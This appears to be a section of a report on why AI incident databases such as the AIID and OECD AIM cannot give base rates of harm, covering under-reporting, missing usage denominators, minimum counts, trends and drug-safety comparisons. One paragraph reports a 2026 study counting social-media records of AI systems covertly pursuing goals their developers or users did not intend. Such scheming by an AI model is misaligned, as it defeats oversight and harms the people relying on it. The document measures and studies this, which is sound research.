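The evidence for the third premise is strong. Mengesha and colleagues used company figures and usage statistics to estimate that about 4 million conversations in 2025 fitted their description of chatbots and self-harm. The AIID has six individual cases, so p is about 1.5 in a million. The 4 million is a rough extrapolation that rests on OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, on OpenAI's own grading of its models' replies, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots and users are similar. But even if it were a hundred times too high, p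 would be only about one in 6,700.

Driverless cars allow a better check, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AIID with 793 of these mandatory reports. The AIID had 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, some of them outside California and some not collisions. Even if all 75 were among the 793, the database would include fewer than one in ten of the reported collisions. A fatal crash is far more likely than that to make the news, so p must vary a great deal within this one technology.

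The share of incidents that the AIID records also varies over time. Monthly counts in the AIID and the California reports had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to 0.20 at best, which was still not statistically significant. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the California reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID's count of autonomous vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a burst of press coverage. The rise could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for a burst, but the AIID shows no sign of the fall in Cruise's collisions.

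Changes in p may also follow changes in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, warns that public attention to AI brings in more incident reports just as usage is growing, and that coverage of individual incidents may later decline as the systems become routine. Some harms have a very low p at any time because, unlike an injury, they involve no distinct event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency and subtle persuasion as examples.

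### Information that could separate r from p

If the first three premises hold even roughly, the conclusion follows. But it only concerns what can be inferred from the count alone, and statisticians have several ways to add other information.

One approach is to find a factor that affects reporting but not harm. For AI incidents, it might be the number of local newspapers in a region. Brennan and colleagues explain that when analysts use the same factors to predict both harm and reporting, two different versions of the model can fit the data equally well. A factor that affects only reporting can distinguish between them, and so can knowing in advance whether some factor makes reporting more or less likely. But the resulting estimates can be very imprecise. In simulations with 50 observations, one factor for harm and a separate one for reporting, they could never rule out that the reporting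 factor had no effect, however strong its true effect was.

Another way to correct for under-reporting is to use an outside estimate of the reporting rate. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) does this for tuberculosis in Brazil, using the World Health Organization's estimates of the share of cases reported to the authorities. The results depend heavily on those estimates. No comparable organisation provides such estimates for AI incidents.

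Repeat reports look more promising, since databases have plenty. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses them to study problems that residents report to a public agency. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the timing of later ones is enough to identify the reporting rate. A crude version for the AIID would assume that reports of every incident arrive independently and at the same average rate. The March 2025 data had 4.9 reports per incident. At that rate, fewer than 1% of incidents would go unreported, so the AIID would have missed only about seven incidents in its entire history. This estimate is absurd because both assumptions are wrong. Reports are not independent, since news outlets copy each other and submitters look for more articles on cases they already have. The rate also varies, since an incident with 58 reports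 plainly did not attract them at the same rate as an incident with one.

The remaining option is to assume something about r. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the AIID than a statistical model can, and use driverless cars to show how. They reason that no company wants to make its cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents within one area must come mostly from changes in miles driven. They then use individual AIID records to identify when Waymo and Cruise started or stopped driving in California. This approach is sensible, and it got the main dates right. But we can't also use it to find out whether the cars became more dangerous, because it assumes the answer.

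### Where the two-child problem stops helping

In the two-child problem, we know the mix of families, so the only unknown is how the report came about. For AI, the corresponding quantity is how often uses end in harm, which is the rate r we are trying to estimate. We therefore have one equation with two unknowns, r and the reporting process.

The possible error is also much larger for incident rates than for the puzzle. If fathers of two boys always mention a boy, the puzzle's answer lies between 1/3 and 1, so a guess in that range is wrong by at most a factor of three. The rates in the first table above differ by a factor of 10,000.

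Estimating a base rate from an incident database is harder than solving the two-child puzzle, even when reporting is fair. The puzzle concerns only families that produced a report, so coarsening at random is enough to solve it, however rare reports are. A base rate must also include the cases that produced no report. If all incidents had exactly the same chance of becoming records, systems A and B would appear in the right proportion, but r could still be almost anything.

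Part of the databases' selection procedure is known, because the AIID publishes its editors' criteria and the OECD describes how AIM picks out articles. Mr Smith, by contrast, never explains why he mentioned a boy. A researcher could apply the published rules to a set of known cases and count how many pass, which would measure the scope filter and, for AIM, much of the capture filter. The other four filters (detection, attribution, recording and disclosure) operate before any database is involved. With the rates invented earlier for medical transcription errors, those four let through 0.45% of cases, and capture and scope together let through 16% of the cases that reach them. In that example, a researcher who knew the published rules perfectly would still have to estimate a factor of more than 200.

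### The missing denominator

Even if every incident became a record (p = 1), we would know only the number of incidents. To get a rate, we would still have to divide by E, and for most uses of AI nobody has a figure for E. This second limit is unrelated to the two-child problem.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls it the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. His point is partly that companies don't publish the numbers. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, for instance, but no one knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. The other part is that it is often unclear what to count. For AI in healthcare he considers three candidates:

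- Every output of a model, including risk scores that no clinician looks at. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds, and current records can't show which of them contributed to a bad outcome.
- Every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation from AI. Hospitals could count these if their record systems flagged them, which most don't.
- Every patient encounter in which AI was active at all. This is the easiest to approximate, but it gives the same weight to an encounter where AI did something trivial as to one where it drove the diagnosis.

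The choice can change which of two hospitals looks safer. In an invented example, hospital X had six harmful incidents in a year, hospital Y had three, and both recorded every one.

| Denominator | X: number | X: rate | Y: number | Y: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 6 per 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 3 per 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 |
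| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 3 per million | 200,000 | 15 per million |

X is twice as dangerous as Y per encounter, equally dangerous per decision, and one-fifth as dangerous per output. A patient choosing a hospital presumably cares about encounters, while an engineer looking for faults may care about outputs. A per-output rate would be a poor target for regulation, though, because a developer could improve it by having the software produce more scores that nobody reads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that exposure is part of what one is trying to evaluate, so it has to be considered first rather than corrected for at the end.

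When researchers can't measure the right denominator, they use a proxy. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. From February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they studied. But after they adjusted for media attention, the number of incidents relative to stars was close to its historical average. They say they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal or the stars had just grown faster than the incidents. A star doesn't show that anyone made a deepfake, so I wouldn't read much into the adjusted figure.

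Santoro regards driverless cars as the one field where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist, because companies record miles. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. They note that this is comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warn against the comparison. Some of the incidents happened outside California, and some are near misses or software faults that no human driver would report to the police. Even if these problems were fixed, knowing E would give only the product r × p, as premise 4 states. The 1.67 estimates that product for press reporting, while the 2.1 estimates it for police reporting.

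For most other systems, only the companies that run them could supply E. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends working with deployers' private audit data instead of relying on public databases alone.

### Would more records help?

As the databases grow, estimates of the product r × p will become more precise, but r will be no better known. Chance alone typically moves a count of 12 records by about 29%, and a count of 1,200 by about 3%. The narrower margin of error may give people more confidence in the wrong number.

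*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures on first doses. The two larger surveys were much less accurate. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points.

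They explain the errors with a formula. If m people out of a population of M respond, then

error = d × √((M − m) / m) × σ

where σ measures how much people differ on the question and d is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey has it. For 250,000 responses from some 255 million adults, the square root is about 32. On a yes-or-no question with a fairly even split, σ is about 0.5. An error of 17 points therefore takes a correlation of only about 0.01, which is far too small for anyone to notice without the official figures. A random sample of eight people would typically be about as far off.

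Incident databases are less suited to estimating rates than those surveys, which at least reached unvaccinated people. Nobody submits a conversation in which nothing went wrong. Every incident in the AIID is an alleged harm or near harm, and that would be true whether AI hurt someone in one use out of ten or one in a billion.

More records help if they come from more complete reporting. As p approaches 1, the count approaches the true number of incidents, just as the survey error disappears when everyone responds. But a growing count alone doesn't show whether the cause is better reporting, wider use or greater danger.

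### When selection does no harm

A better objection is that selection matters only if it is related to what one wants to know. If the press ignores most incidents but covers every kind at the same rate, the incidents it covers should be a fair sample.

This is right for some questions, and there is an exact condition. Let Y be the feature of interest, X whatever one holds fixed, and S = 1 if a case is in the data. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), a neuroscience paper, gives the result, which comes from Bareinboim and colleagues. Under standard assumptions, the selected data give the right distribution of Y for each value of X,

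P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X),

if and only if Y is independent of S given X. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) stresses the "only if": when the condition fails, the selected data can't recover the distribution by themselves. Selection may depend on X as much as it likes. A database that strongly favours English-language chatbots can still show what share of English-language chatbot incidents involve children, provided that incidents involving children are no more likely to enter than the others.

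Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, 300 of them involving children. If the database records 5% of each kind, it has 50 records, 15 of them about children, which gives the correct share of 30%. If it records 10% of the incidents involving children and 5% of the rest, it has 65 records, 30 of them about children, which gives a share of 46%.

The condition that selection not depend on Y can't hold for a base rate, where Y is whether a given use of the system led to an incident. A harmless use has no chance of becoming a record, while a harmful one has chance p. Selection therefore depends on Y whatever else is held fixed, unless p is zero and there are no records. The objection can support claims about the make-up of incidents or the ratio between two systems' rates, but not claims about the rates themselves.

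Relative patterns in self-selected data also need checking. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argues that big self-selected surveys can reveal such patterns despite getting overall levels wrong. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, similarly objects that the correlation d doesn't help to judge whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. But when Bradley and colleagues ranked the American states by vaccination, the rank correlation between the Facebook survey and the official figures was only 0.31 in March 2021, rising to 0.78 in May. Nobody could have known which month's ranking to trust without the official figures.

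The condition probably fails for the data in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, more than any other kind of failure. This may well be how generative AI does harm, but some harms are more likely to be reported than others. A company that loses money to a deepfake of its boss knows that something has happened and has reason to say so, while a person who believes a chatbot's false answer may never find out. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonations are over-reported, and that the use of AI at work or in universities is under-reported when people hide it. Since who suffers a harm is related to whether anyone reports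 it, the shares in the data could be some way from the true ones.

### Databases as a starting point

Li and colleagues nonetheless call incident repositories "important starting points" for estimating how often harms occur, a few lines after explaining why their own data may misrepresent that frequency. The two statements are compatible if a starting point is somewhere to begin before collecting other data. The chatbot study by Mengesha and colleagues is a fair example of what that involves. They used the records as concrete cases to help define the harm and as a minimum for the true number. The estimate of 4 million came from elsewhere, and the minimum was so far below it that it barely affected the result.

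They could not have scaled up from the six individual cases. Estimating incidents from records requires dividing by p, and here they could find p only if they already had an estimate of the incidents.

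## Minimum counts and trends from reported cases

Even without a base rate, a database might support a minimum count or a trend. We can't scale six recorded cases up to a total without knowing p, but they do show that the total is at least six. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how often AI causes harm might still be able to tell whether it happens more often than last year. The minimum is reliable once someone has cleaned the records. The trend is harder to defend, although people quote it far more often.

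### A minimum count

Mengesha and colleagues call incident databases a "hard lower bound" on harm, because the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number on record. This holds for any value of p, whether the press notices one case in two or one in a million. But the count must include only genuine, distinct incidents, and the number of records can differ from that count in several ways.

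Some records may be untrue, because the AIID accepts alleged harms and the OECD does not verify the articles used in AIM. When a family sues a chatbot company over a suicide, the death is usually beyond doubt, but the chatbot's part in it is an allegation. The lawsuits therefore give a firm minimum for deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot, and a less firm one for deaths that a chatbot helped to cause. A researcher who doubts one of six cases can leave it out and still report a minimum of five.

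Other records concern harm that may not have occurred. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* removed duplicates from its 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of which came from AIM. But it also included cases with only a credible risk of harm, and flagged those in which the reporting could not confirm the outcome. Two coders working separately agreed only moderately on the flags (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So 1,331 is not a minimum for the number of incidents in which a child was harmed.

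Duplicates also inflate the count, since coverage outside AIM's four-day window can create a second entry. The OECD has a language model compare each new entry with the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, which should catch some repeats but evidently doesn't catch enough. A suicide can make the news when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the company settles. Lawsuits were common among the AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues examined. Court records have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found four duplicate pairs among 415 AI lawsuits, including one defamation claim against OpenAI that appeared under both a state and a federal court.

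Analysis can introduce double counting even when the records contain no duplicates. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts the AIID's incidents into 13 types of harm, and an incident can belong to several, so adding up the totals for each type overcounts the incidents. Adding up totals from different databases can also count incidents twice. If the AIID has six individual cases and AIM has three, the safe minimum is six, because the three may be among the six.

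Mengesha and colleagues are not very worried about overcounting. They argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. Unlike their first argument, this one relies on p being small. It is safe for chatbot conversations, where the true number is probably in the millions. But it could fail for fatal robotaxi crashes, because nearly every one makes the news and two entries per crash would put the count above the true number.

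Composite records, which cover many events in one entry, create the opposite temptation to count everything the story mentions. Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to estimate how many cases of harm each matching entry represents. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face-recognition match, the AIID had six matching entries in 2022 and six in 2024. The model estimated that the 2022 entries represented six arrests and the 2024 entries 15 to 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in each year over the same period. For investment scams that used deepfakes, the model estimated 13 to 1,101 victims from 13 entries in 2024 and 23 to 970,166 from 21 entries in 2025.

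By default, the model receives only an entry's title, its short description and the names of the parties. Mengesha and colleagues reported whether the model and human raters agreed on which entries matched the question, but not whether they agreed on the number of cases. A composite story can raise the minimum count if its source counted actual cases. A figure based on a reporter's guess or a model's reading of a summary is an estimate and can be too high.

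In the 2025 chatbot entries, nearly all of the model's 10,014 or more harmful conversations come from two composite stories. One reported how many OpenAI users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other counted chatbot personas that appeared to promote harms such as suicide. Neither counted conversations in which a chatbot encouraged anyone to hurt themselves, so the hard minimum from the AIID is the six individual cases, not 10,014.

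A minimum count of six is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but we can infer little about the total number of cases from it unless we have reason to think that most cases become known.

### What a trend requires

The most widely quoted trend in AI incidents comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which charts the AIID's yearly totals. These stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The report's chapter on responsible AI highlights the last two figures as evidence that documented incidents "continued to rise". It adds that AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and that both databases show a sharp increase.

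The word "documented" is accurate, and Stanford HAI warns that the AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. But this skew could be the same every year and so have little effect on the trend. The section on incidents doesn't discuss any change in the skew, which would distort the trend much more.

Suppose that E1, r1 and p1 are the exposure, base rate and reporting probability in one year, and E2, r2 and p2 are the same quantities in the next. The expected number of records in each year is p × r × E, so dividing one year by the other gives

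N2 / N1 = (E2 / E1) × (r2 / r1) × (p2 / p1)

and therefore

r2 / r1 = (N2 / N1) / [(E2 / E1) × (p2 / p1)]

Estimating a trend requires less than estimating a rate, because p only has to stay the same. If one incident in 10,000 becomes a record in both years, p2 / p1 is 1 and drops out. Mengesha and colleagues point out, in favour of trends, that a stable bias cancels when you compare two periods, provided that you measure both in the same way. But the change in exposure and the evidence that p was stable both have to come from other sources.

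The AIID's total grew from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a rise that large. The implied change in the base rate is shown below for some hypothetical changes in exposure and reporting.

| Exposure | Reporting probability | Base rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.55 |
| Doubled | Same | 0.78 |
| Doubled | Doubled | 0.39 |
| Doubled | Halved | 1.55 |
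| Tripled | Halved | 1.04 |

The same 362 records could mean that AI became 55% more dangerous per use or 61% less dangerous.

Treating "AI" as one category can also make trends misleading. If people shift from a safe kind of AI to a riskier kind, the overall rate rises even though the rate for each kind stays the same. Trends across the whole AIID are also very hard to see because it lacks a comprehensive structure, according to Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech, quoted in TIME.

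MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's records by type and reports how each type's share of incidents changes over time. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI that wasn't capable or robust enough declined. The number of incidents in a category can rise even as its share falls. For example, a category that fell from 40% of 233 incidents to 30% of 362 would have grown from about 93 incidents to about 109. MIT describes the patterns as only indicative, because the reporting is voluntary.

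### Why the reporting probability moves

Some changes in p come from the databases' procedures. AIM switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier incidents with the new method to make the series consistent. Until that is finished, a chart from 2020 to 2026 compares counts produced by two different methods.

Contributors can also change. Verizon's annual report on data breaches relies on whichever organisations supply data that year. It counted 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In a case study on cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and a different mix of contributors. A few people submit a large part of the AIID's reports, so its count could also fall if one of them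 lost interest.

Reporting delays make the latest year's count too low. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AIID, so many incidents from late 2025 would not have been in the database when the year ended. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AIID's totals from the previous AI Index, both note that the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years. A comparison between years is fair only if incidents from both years have had the same amount of time to be added. Delay is at least fairly easy to correct for. If 70% of incidents normally appear within a year, you can divide a one-year-old count by 0.7, as long as reporting hasn't sped up or slowed down. The AIID publishes a chart of its reporting lag, which would help.

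Changes in public attention are harder to adjust for. Abraham and colleagues measured attention to deepfakes by Google searches for the word, and adjusted the incident counts for changes in those searches. But a real increase in deepfake fraud would also make people search for the word, so the adjustment could remove part of the increase in harm along with the increase in reporting.

Their paper also describes how easily a trend claim spreads. In 2026 the AIID wrote in an informal blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed the finding to a "study".

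Another approach is to compare incidents with the amount of talk about them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals their developers or users did not intend, and for closely related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If p rose in proportion to the volume of discussion, r × E rose about 2.9-fold. Attention is therefore less likely to explain the whole increase. But the systems may not have schemed more per task. People may have given them many more tasks, and the habit of posting screenshots of AI misbehaviour could have spread faster than general discussion did.

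Agreement between the AIID and AIM doesn't show that incidents are rising either, because both depend on the press and both counts would rise if newspapers became more interested in AI. Stanford HAI's report also includes a McKinsey survey, which doesn't rely on journalists. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. There seems to have been an increase within this small group of organisations, but the survey doesn't adjust for how much more they used AI.

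### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues' main case study estimates harm and exposure separately, as the equation requires. They consider conversations in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask how many of these each year have the chatbot encouraging the thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
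|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations attributed to the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000 or more |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
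| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The three AIM cases from 2025 involved harm to four people. The estimates in the last three rows do not use the databases.

Mengesha and colleagues start from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which was 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and interpolate linearly between those dates. About 18% of these users are in the United States. To include other chatbots, they divide by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gives 34 million American weekly users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. They then estimate exposure using OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate harm, they multiply exposure by the share of replies that OpenAI graded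 as undesired, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

This takes a lot of assumptions:

- Other chatbots have similar users and give similar replies to ChatGPT, and web traffic is a fair guide to their number of users.
- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to American users in every month from January 2024.
- Explicit signs of planning or intent are a good stand-in for seeking support, although many people seek support without mentioning a plan.
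- OpenAI's grades, which come from "challenging" conversations, apply to all the conversations in question.
- The grades for GPT-4o also apply to the models before it, for which there are no data.
- Each user at risk has one such conversation a week. In reality, some have several, and a long conversation can count in more than one week.

Most of these errors affect the trend less than the totals. Harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure cancels the 0.15% and leaves the average share of undesired replies. That share is 60% in 2024, by assumption, and about 33% in 2025. The fall to 0.56 of the earlier level therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's grades for its own newer models. Those models may well be safer, but the case study doesn't test this independently, and none of the result comes from the databases.

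Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, although total harm still went up. To reflect their uncertainty, they assume that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly draw random values from roughly those ranges and check the direction of both trends. Under these assumptions, about 82% of draws are mitigating and 14% are "escalating" (both trends rising). In the rest, the change is too small to count.

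The weights they publish are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The unclassifiable share is so large because they apply a discount when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. They also draw harm and exposure independently, although they calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out, so in that respect the weights are too cautious. But the ranges are rough guesses, and the calculation doesn't check whether OpenAI's grades hold for other companies' chatbots.

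The case study also allows a rough check on whether p was stable, which Mengesha and colleagues don't make. AIID matches rose sixfold while estimated harm rose 1.7-fold. If both measured the same thing, p, the chance that a harmful conversation reached the database, would have risen about 3.6-fold in a year. But the matches are database entries, some of them safety tests or composites, while the estimate is of conversations. Individual cases rose only from two to six, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 1.7-fold growth when the numbers are so small. This is therefore only weak evidence against a stable p.

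Taken at face value, the AIID entries give the wrong direction for the trend. The separate estimate is that chatbots became a little over half as dangerous per conversation, but six times as many matches from three times as many conversations would imply that they became twice as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues' procedure guards against this error by not reporting a trend from the databases when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

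### Incidents per unit of usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company attempts something similar for generative AI as a whole. It wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so it built an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. Each index is the average of data series scaled to their 2023 values.

The incident index combines AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines users of Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight. By 2025, the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

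In the equation, this ratio tracks r × p. If p had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no improvement in safety. The analysts suspect that, in the AIID, the loss of coverage as AI becomes routine "heavily dominates" the extra reports that growing attention brings, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The company disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations, and many of its actions prevent harm rather than record it.

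The analysts tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the other, which left out both the AIID and the lawsuits and so used only the company disclosures. The analysts attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable, since Anthropic's series has no usable figure for that year. But the fall also depends on having at least one of the two public sources in the index. The test can show that no single series drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that the AIID and the lawsuits share. Both may lag behind usage, which is growing several-fold a year, because stories and lawsuits take time to appear.

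The size of the fall also depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell by 12.5% in one year. Spending and processed text can grow faster than opportunities for harm, for example when newer models produce much more text to answer the same question. The paper calls its conclusion "directional but not definitive". The fall is good evidence that usage has outgrown reported incidents, but much weaker evidence that each use has become safer.

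### A trend from mandatory reports

The trend for driverless vehicles is better founded. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that meet set criteria, so p depends much less on what interests journalists. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, though some crashes may appear twice because more than one company reported them. They estimate the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of reports nearly doubled. Their method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91% here.

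The mileage is the weakest part of the calculation because no published total covered all of 2025. The total used was scaled up from Waymo's own figures, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the lower share alone and about 7.5 with the higher. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell whichever estimate is right.

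## Comparing kinds of report, as drug-safety databases do

Medicine and aviation regulators were collecting incident reports decades before AI incident databases existed, and they warn against calculating rates from those reports. Drug-safety researchers often instead compare the mix of reports about one product with the mix about others. This method requires no exposure figure and can work even when most incidents go unreported, but some kinds of publicity can invalidate it.

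### Official warnings about rates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of suspected side effects from patients, health workers and drug companies. Until 2026, it kept the drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). A combined database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), then replaced FAERS. The FDA states that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of the events they describe, or how often they occur.

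Anyone who searches the FDA's data must first accept a disclaimer, which the law firm Reed Smith reprinted because it could help drug companies challenge plaintiffs' experts. According to the disclaimer, the database alone can't show incidence because events are under-reported (the unknown p) and it lacks information about how often people use each drug (the unknown E). The disclaimer also rules out using the data alone to compare rates between products or over time. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, and drug companies are legally required to submit theirs, so even a large, partly mandatory database can have these problems.

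The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, whatever the cause. According to the VAERS guide, only a small fraction of adverse events are reported, and people probably report serious and unexpected ones more often than minor ones such as sore arms. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* adds that the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable, so one can't calculate how often an event occurs. COVID-19 was an exception because CDC received reliable counts of doses. But dividing reports by doses still gives only r × p, and some reports describe coincidences. Infants receive many vaccines at the age when sudden infant death is most common, so some deaths will follow a vaccination by chance. A count of VAERS reports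 therefore doesn't give even a minimum for the harm caused by vaccines.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a selection of 50 reports about drones, warns that one cannot infer how prevalent a problem is from the fact that it was reported. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, and doesn't know whether that is over half of all such cases or a small fraction. Near-collisions may seem more common in one area than another only because more pilots there know about the system. NASA does accept the number of reports as a minimum for the number of actual cases. The FAA generally advises against using the data to estimate distributions or trends, and recommends using them to find hazards.

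Pilots have a reporting incentive that AI companies lack, because the FAA waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the person responsible files a report within ten days. One of the 50 drone reports came from a search-and-rescue pilot who reread his flight authorisation at home and realised he had given a demonstration outside the area it covered. A newspaper would probably not have found that case. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023. But immunity appeals most to people who think they have broken a rule, so it probably changes the mix of reports as well as the number. NASA's analysts then make a further selection, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports submitted enter the database.

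A single report can still be useful. After an ASRS alert in 2023, an FAA office confirmed that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and it arranged a correction without needing to know how many pilots had noticed.

### How much goes unreported

Drug-safety researchers have measured p by looking for side effects themselves and estimating how many never reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries, which collected data intensively in hospitals or general practice. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

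In other words, the median p was about 0.06, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. Scaling up 100 reports would give about 1,700 reactions using the median, but anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 using that range. Even these figures may be too low, because an intensive search can also miss reactions.

Serious harm did not reliably lead to better reporting. In the five general-practice studies that compared them, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median rate for serious reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median rate was 85%.

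Estimates for single conditions vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening disease in which the skin detaches. Canada's national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of them. In a single-centre Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, 71.6% of cases had been reported. These harms are similar, so a researcher could not have guessed p from severity alone.

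There doesn't seem to be a newer overall figure. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions are reported. Even so, a reporting probability of 6% is about 40,000 times the rough estimate of 1.5 in a million for harmful chatbot conversations in the AIID.

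### Reports that follow publicity

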